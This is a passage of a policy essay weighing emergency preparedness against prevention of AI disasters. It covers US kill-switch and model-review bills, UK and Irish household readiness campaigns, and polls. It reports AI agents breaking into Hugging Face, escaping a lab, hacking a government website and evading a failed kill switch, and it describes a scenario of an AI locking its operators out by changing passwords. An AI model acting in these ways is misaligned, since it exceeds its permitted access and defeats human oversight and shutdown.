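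These pauses were a form of prevention, since a company cannot lose control of a system while it is switched off. They were also voluntary, and OpenAI kept the right to decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume. The White House preferred to leave such decisions to the companies, and on 29 September six of them signed an unenforceable accord on self-regulation.

### The companies' rehearsals

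The Axios report of 9 October described the industry's own emergency planning. Curi found that executives thought no regulation could pass at the time, but wanted to influence the laws that Congress would turn to after a disaster. They assumed that the Democrats would do well in the November elections and try to shut AI down quickly. They also expected this to be difficult, because much of the economy now depends on building data centres and people can already download many models capable of harm.

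Specialists disagree about how soon such a disaster might come. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

Most protective plans could affect prevention only indirectly, by calming voters or using up money, but the rehearsals are partly about prevention law itself. If company briefings persuade Congress to choose a reporting rule over a pause, the planning will have weakened prevention, at least according to people who want a pause. The briefings might also keep Congress from passing an unworkable law. One Democratic aide told Axios that the parties had cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID. This suggests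 that Congress could pass a law very quickly after a disaster, and that whoever had a draft ready would have a large influence on it.

Congress has also begun to prepare. In November a cross-party group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as partly a rapid-response body. When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members will use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. The industry contacts may be the same people who have been rehearsing their explanations for such incidents. An independent investigator would be a useful check on them, and *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a proposal for one.

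### The British minister's speech

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that someone or something would breach Britain's cyber defences. He pointed to an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records.

Some of his programme was already working. Two pilot schemes had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), and the government planned to extend the schemes. The AI Security Institute had also regained access to the newest American models for testing.

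ITPro reports that Nuala Polo criticised the announcement for putting no obligation on developers and for containing no new regulatory power or timetable. She added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services. This would be a serious weakness, because a water company can report that its pumps have stopped but may not know that an agent escaped from a laboratory the week before. Only the developer can report the escape, and others may never learn of a near miss.

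A questioner asked Narayan whether British safeguards were futile unless the United States adopted similar ones. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he replied that Britain had to work internationally but that national measures were "an important part of the toolkit". His answer is stronger for protection than for prevention, because a hospital's backup works wherever the attacking model came from, but Britain has limited power over a company that trains its models in California.

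The response plans ministers announced did not replace a forthcoming bill on the most advanced AI, since the government's AI update of 7 September had listed none. This makes it less likely that ministers announced the plans to avoid regulating developers. The plans also failed to satisfy the opposition. The Liberal Democrats said the government had "failed to rise to the occasion" and demanded an immediate pause on superintelligence. A parliamentary committee was due to question the leading AI companies the next day. Ministers might still have felt more pressure to legislate without any plans to announce.

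### American bills on shutdowns and reviews

Three bills in the House of Representatives show how far American prevention had got by the end of November.

| Bill | Main proposal | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (July) | The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system | In the Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Federal oversight of advanced AI, with limits on state rules | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |
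| American AI Security Act (November) | The National Security Agency (NSA) would review powerful models before release | With the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |

Rep. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out its terms. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Systems that the operator offers to others would be covered only if they also earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop these systems and report incidents within 15 days. The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day.

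The bill followed the break-in at Hugging Face but might not apply to another one like it. It covers systems offered to outside customers, and incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a structured test, and OpenAI had not released the model. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline is also much longer than those in California, New York or the European code.

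A shutdown order is useful only if the switch works. Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up that had to pause its testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system changes the passwords on its own servers and locks its operators out. The article treats this as science fiction, but the scenario is a fair reason to want a switch that works without a password, such as one that cuts the power.

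Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, made an argument close to the displacement claim. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warned that a legal requirement could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies would meet the minimum and stop competing to be safer. American flood rules offer some support, since so much building takes place just outside the regulated area. But the companies were free to compete on safety before July, and several still failed to contain their agents. A minimum standard is more likely to help where some firms are below it than where all are above it.

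The American AI Security Act is closer to prevention in the ordinary sense. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing or substantially changing it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, a June executive order had asked only for voluntary access.

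A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This would stop officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but it would also make the quality of the review depend on the NSA's staffing. An agency with enough experts for three reviews at a time would struggle to finish on time if five companies submitted models in the same month.

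The elections changed the prospects for these bills. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and will take control in January. Lieu, newly elected to his party's fourth-ranking House post, wanted his bill passed before then. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also hoped for a vote before 3 January on an AI bill from the summer. That bill would give a federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US try to lock in weak regulation of AI", 2026). Obernolte's Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter laws, but he had not agreed to her changes.

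Even after the new majority takes office in January, any bill must survive a veto by an administration that wants light regulation, as Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A narrow bill with Republican sponsors might get those votes, but a pause on AI development almost certainly would not.

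### Emergency powers

Some of the sharpest criticism of emergency planning came from people worried about the government. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency had occurred. Outside libertarian circles, a lecture on presidential power that LawAI published lists the expansion of emergency powers as the first of five ways AI will concentrate authority in the White House.

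This objection differs from the reassurance, displacement and futility claims. An emergency plan could leave the public alert, take nothing away from prevention and work perfectly, and still give a president powers that he never gives up. Gruetzemacher had made a related point, that a good recovery must preserve accountable government. The objection is also a reason to write the rules early, because a president who had to improvise during a blackout might accept no restraint. Lieu's bill would impose at least some by requiring the department to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown.

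Senator Bernie Sanders, who had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August to pause, told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a "national emergency", though he was not invoking any legal power. Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* replied that such talk could become a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real emergency followed. The false missile alert in Hawaii shows why this is worth taking seriously, but that alert was wrong when it was sent, whereas Sanders said only that AI might turn out to be safe and that he would rather not take the chance. The fact that no disaster has happened yet does not make his warning false.

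### Be Ready

The British government launched a household campaign called Be Ready on 22 October. It covers storms, floods, cyberattacks and other disruptions. It is not an AI programme, but its advice would also be useful in an AI-driven attack on the water supply.

The UK government advises people to prepare to manage for three days without normal services. Each person needs three litres of drinking water a day, so a family of four should store 36 litres, plus some for washing and cooking. IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* also lists food that needs no cooking, medicines, a torch, a battery-powered or wind-up radio, cash and a written list of telephone numbers. People can add items gradually to their normal shopping. Those who may need extra help in a power cut, such as families with children under five, can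 register for free with their electricity, gas and water suppliers.

The campaign is supposed to run openly for three years, whereas the government had meant to hold back *Protect and Survive* until war seemed close. Wes Streeting, the defence secretary, asked people to be "alert but not alarmed". Officials in the 1950s had hoped for a similar balance between fear and terror.

Many people went shopping. The figures in the table come from IBTimes Australia's *Britain Tells Households to Stockpile Three Days of Supplies*.

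| Product | Reported rise in sales | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bottled water | 67% | Market researchers, first ten days |
| Tinned and jarred food | 37% | Market researchers, first ten days |
| Hand sanitiser | 83% | Market researchers, first ten days |
| Tinned products | 40% | Iceland supermarkets, first weekend |
| Torches | 284% | Maplin, an electronics retailer |
| Power banks | 106% | Maplin |
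| Radios | 92% | Maplin |

Some of the rise in torch sales may be seasonal, because the clocks go back at the end of October. Hackers had also been attacking fridges and freezers in European supermarkets, which gave people another reason to buy tinned food. Total food shop sales rose by only 0.8 per cent in October, so there was no general rush to stock up.

The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that people withdrew the equivalent of about €1.75 billion (roughly £1.5 billion) from British cash machines in a single week after the launch. British machines paid out something like £80 billion a year in the mid-2020s, which is also about £1.5 billion a week. Without figures for the weeks before the launch, readers can't tell from this number whether people withdrew any extra cash.

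A YouGov poll, *Three in ten Britons have an emergency stockpile*, is better evidence that the message reached people. Three in ten Britons said they had an emergency stockpile, and almost a quarter said they had bought something for one in the past month. In Sweden, 22 per cent said they had improved their supplies in the year after the 2018 brochure. The questions differed and people exaggerate in surveys, but the British response seems to have been at least as strong.

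Critics complained both that the campaign was frightening and that it was not frank enough. An audience member on the BBC's *Question Time* accused Streeting of scaremongering and predicted panic buying. Streeting answered that the campaign was about everyday threats such as wildfires, floods and frozen pipes, but at other times he had named cyberattacks and said the advice was partly about state-sponsored terrorism from Russia. The PoliticsHome opinion piece *The public want the full truth about the threats they face* (2026) argued that half-truths could do more harm than good.

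### Ireland's missing 72 hours

Ireland launched its campaign, Be Emergency Ready, on 28 August and sent households a booklet in September. The Journal revealed that the government had dropped a plan to tell people to be self-sufficient for at least 72 hours because it feared the number would make them anxious.

Some people were anxious anyway. One person posted about having roughly 500 litres of water and some tinned food. A mother on a parenting forum called the advice "overwhelming and frightening", and an older person who had not received the booklet did not know "what this panic is for". Shops in Dublin sold more radios and battery-powered lamps. The taoiseach, Micheál Martin, called the booklet "wise counsel" but said threats were "much higher" because of advanced technology.

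Removing the 72 hours also made the advice harder to follow. The booklet says each person needs two to three litres of water a day, but readers can't work out how much to store without knowing the number of days. On Witte's theory, this was the wrong detail to cut, because people cope better with a threat when they can see exactly what to do about it. The anthropologist Mark Maguire told The Journal that the message was vague about the danger and very specific about the supplies, and that this combination was almost guaranteed to cause anxiety. He wanted the government to say what the threats were.

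Pete Lunn, who leads behavioural research at Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, was less worried. He said that a booklet can make people overestimate an unlikely danger by bringing it to mind, but that this might not be bad if it led them to prepare. He knew of no evidence that it had caused panic. Forum posts cannot resolve the question, because people who read the booklet and put it in a drawer had no reason to write about it.

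Leaving the mention of 72 hours out of the Irish booklet may have prevented some alarm, but nobody has compared versions with and without it. Even so, Ireland's experience suggests that vagueness does not reliably keep people calm.

### Polls on trust and regulation

Neither campaign appears to have falsely reassured people, since those who feel safe do not usually buy torches. But these preparations show only that people took power cuts seriously, not how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who has stored 36 litres of water at home might feel ready for "cyberattacks" and assume that this covers AI too.

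Two surveys are relevant to the question, but neither answers it. After the launch, YouGov asked more than 1,000 British parents who should be most responsible for preparing the country for shortages of food or water. LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds* reports that 65 per cent said the government and 28 per cent said individuals or families. Nearly four-fifths wanted the government to publish a plan for keeping food available. So the advice to store tins had not persuaded most parents that preparing was mainly their job. A climate campaign group paid for the poll, and there is no earlier result to compare it with. The poll also found that 29 per cent of parents would struggle to afford the supplies, rising to 45 per cent in households with incomes under £25,000.

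In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of US voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This suggests strong feeling, but some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills or construction near their homes. The poll does not measure support for testing models before release.

No published poll seems to compare the same people's views on AI regulation before and after a preparedness campaign. Britain is well placed to run a similar study. The Cabinet Office scheduled its *UK public survey of risk perception, resilience and preparedness* (2026) for release on 19 August, two months before Be Ready began. It covers how likely and serious people think various emergencies are, what they have done to prepare and whom they hold responsible. If the government repeats the survey in 2027, it could add a question on whether AI developers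 should need permission to release powerful models. Even without earlier answers for comparison, researchers could see whether people who had prepared were less supportive of regulation than people who had not.

### Protection and prevention grew together

Protection and prevention both expanded from July to December 2026. This rules out the crudest form of the displacement claim, that a government or company that plans for a disaster stops trying to prevent one. It is much weaker evidence against the usual form, that planning leads them to do less prevention than they otherwise would, because the break-ins gave them reason to do more of both.

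Suppose the incidents led a government to start ten preventive measures, but emergency planning took up so much of its officials' time that they finished only seven. An outsider would see seven new measures and an emergency plan, and might conclude that planning had not hindered prevention. Conversely, if planning had made ministers take the danger more seriously and add two measures, the outsider would mistakenly attribute those to the incidents too.

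The order of events offers a little evidence on whether protective planning affected prevention. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training within weeks of their own failures, and neither company cited a government emergency plan as a reason to start or stop. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill before most of the protective measures existed. In a November speech, Gottheimer asked for both compulsory reviews of AI models and more staff and money at CISA, the agency that helps defend water systems and hospitals, so he evidently did not think that one made the other unnecessary. Senators had just proposed about $77 million more for CISA, an increase of roughly 3 per cent after the staff cuts of 2025.

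Britain is the better place to check whether protective planning draws effort away from prevention, because both may need the same people. The AI Security Institute tests the newest models, and the government is also consulting it on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
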